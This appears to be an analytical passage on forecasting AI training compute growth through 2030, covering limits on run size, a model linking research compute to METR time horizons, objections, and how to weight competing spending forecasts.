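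As long as the largest runs' share can keep rising, a slowdown in total spending would only partly slow the growth of training compute. If hyperscalers' spending stopped growing but developers kept increasing that share at the same pace, training compute would still grow about threefold a year.

The share can't rise that fast for much longer, though. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2030. If a single run can use at most 10% of what the world's chips can do in a year, the largest possible run would be about 1.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP under constant growth in spending, 1.5 × 10³⁰ under the halving rule and 0.7 × 10³⁰ under the analysts' forecast.

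So the limit on a run's share lowers the forecast more than the strongest size discount does. A forecaster who extends the fivefold trend to 2030 assumes either that one developer can use more than a tenth of the world's AI computing for a single model, or that spending will grow more than 60% a year.

### What a compute slowdown could do to AI progress

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI's abilities. They measure ability by time horizon, a metric from the research nonprofit METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would take to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

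In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on an algorithmic multiplier A, which measures how much further better methods make that compute go:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve when researchers run experiments, which use experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is above zero, progress from a fixed amount of experimental compute keeps slowing. If experimental compute keeps growing exponentially, A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of that compute.

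Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute grow together. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Research compute here means training and experiments combined, without the chips that serve customers. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at fairly constant rates in the past, so the model implies that γ is constant too. If growth in research compute halves, growth in the time horizon also halves.

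They estimate γ at about 0.45, and related research puts λ/β at about 0.95. With those values, ten times as much research compute eventually gives a time horizon almost eight times as long. A little less than half of that gain, on a log scale, comes from better algorithms, so in this model slower compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

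To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same training methods, so differences in ability should come mostly from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

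They then built a history of OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the future, they used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–2030 rate and that computing per dollar would keep improving at its past pace.

On this path, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than on the straight trend. At 50% reliability, the delay is four years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. For example, suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months afterward. A milestone that is two doublings away when the slowdown begins arrives 14 months late, while one that is six doublings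 away arrives 42 months late.

A size discount implies much shorter delays than the analysts' forecast does. In this model, AI reaches a given ability when research compute reaches a given level, so a delay in compute is also a delay in ability. If research compute keeps pace with the world's chip stock, milestones expected at the end of 2030 would arrive about four months late under the halving rule and less than two weeks late if 4 points are subtracted per tenfold increase. Under the analysts' forecast, they would arrive more than two years late.

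### Objections to the compute-only model

The most debatable assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and not on labor. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers as well, halving compute growth slowed growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so adding labor changes the result only slightly.

AI labor could make much more, but the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without additional chips. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that AI is already speeding up research. It was published by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, though it would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. METR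 guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speedup, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

If that speedup persisted and compute growth halved, progress would be about 0.85 times its historical pace, assuming the two effects multiply. The compute-only model would predict 0.5 times. But the effects may not multiply, because AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an earlier forecast from the same group, better AI coding matters less and less as labs run short of experimental compute. In its median case, AI's growing skill at choosing experiments isn't enough by itself to keep accelerating research without more chips.

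Time horizons have also stopped growing at a constant rate, and the compute-only model needs that constant rate to show that γ is constant. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that METR's newer data show faster growth since 2024. Kokotajlo put the doubling time at about four months, and Lifland at four and a half. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Time horizons may have grown faster because companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which models learn from feedback on their attempts at tasks. That boost would have to fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute.

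The delays would be longer if extra compute helps less as models grow. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the projected delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. The delays would probably be shorter if AI can do much of the research itself.

### What current forecasters assume about compute after 2027

Epoch AI writes on its dashboard that the main trends in compute, cost and data center size "appear set to continue through 2030". One of its studies extends such trends to predict how many AI models will be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In its central projection, the number rises from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

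Other work from Epoch AI points to slower growth, including its argument about lead times and its estimate that training runs will stop getting longer around 2027. In its newsletter on the labs' share of the world's chips, Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in capital spending is not guaranteed after 2026. These forecasts come from different researchers at different times and concern different quantities, so anyone who cites "Epoch's projection" for 2030 needs to specify which one.

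Since December 2025, the AI Futures Project has assumed that the leading developer's compute will grow more slowly as the industry runs into limits on chip production, investment and energy (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*). Expecting slower growth in compute and in the number of human researchers pushed back the project's forecast of a superhuman coder by about a year. The forecast moved back about five years in total, mostly for other reasons, such as a smaller expected boost from AI-assisted research.

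The group has revised its forecasts several times in 2026, but not because of compute. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts of fully automated coding earlier by about a year and a half, citing faster growth in time horizons and the performance of new models. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The compute figures in the August model still dated from December 2025, and Halstead expected more AI spending than they implied.

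By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both milestones arrive that early, slower compute growth after 2027 would come too late to affect them, but it could still affect what happens next, including how quickly companies can put such AI to use.

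Some forecasts also share inputs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects the world's AI compute through 2031, draws heavily on a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, so agreement between the two would be only weak evidence that either is right.

Financial forecasters disagree even about spending in 2027. S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest hyperscalers to spend more than $1.3 trillion, and TrendForce expects nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion. The consensus forecast that Vanguard charts is about $1.1 trillion, though for a different group of companies. Of these forecasts, only the consensus gives figures through 2030.

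### Mixing the rules

If a forecaster is unsure which rule is right and lowers the trend line as a compromise, the forecast may match none of the likely outcomes. If spending either keeps growing quickly or levels off, a forecast in the middle will be too low in the first case and too high in the second.

The alternative is to give each rule a weight and combine the probabilities. The weights below are only an illustration.

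| Rule | Weight | Capex in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 35% | $6.3 trillion |
| Log growth halves per tenfold increase | 20% | $4.6 trillion |
| Cap at 2% of world output | 15% | $2.9 trillion |
| Spending levels off after 2027 | 30% | $1.5 trillion |

Each rule's forecast also needs a range, because the starting growth rate could be wrong even if the rule is right. Suppose the outcome has about a one-in-three chance of differing from a rule's forecast by more than a factor of 1.5. This range is reasonable for a four-year forecast, since analysts have missed hyperscaler spending by 23 to 30% in a single year.

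The combined forecast then has a median of about $3.7 trillion and an 80% range from $1.2 trillion to $8.3 trillion. With the halving rule alone and the same margin of error, the median would be $4.6 trillion and the 80% range $2.8 trillion to $7.7 trillion. The medians aren't far apart, but the chance that 2030 spending will be below $1.5 trillion is about 16% under the combined forecast and only 0.3% under the halving rule. That 0.3% is much too low, because $1.5 trillion is roughly analysts' central forecast.

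Mixing also makes it easier to see how much each belief matters. Dropping the size discount and giving its 20% to constant growth raises the median from $3.7 trillion to $4.1 trillion. Moving 10 percentage points from "levels off" to constant growth raises it to $4.4 trillion. A forecaster with limited time would therefore learn more by studying how companies will finance data centers in 2028 than by refining the size rule.

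The AI Futures Project combines its forecasts in a similar way. For *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each author weighted three methods of predicting automated coding, and the model mixed the results. Halstead then widened the range by hand because the model's forecast seemed overconfident, lowering the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%.

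Lifland also moved the central date for the AI 2027 scenario. The model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and Lifland pushed the median back to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026, Lifland still thought this was a good decision. Three months later, Lifland and the other authors expected an even more capable AI in 2027, before the original model's date for a superhuman coder. A wider range would have allowed for unknown problems without making the central forecast worse.
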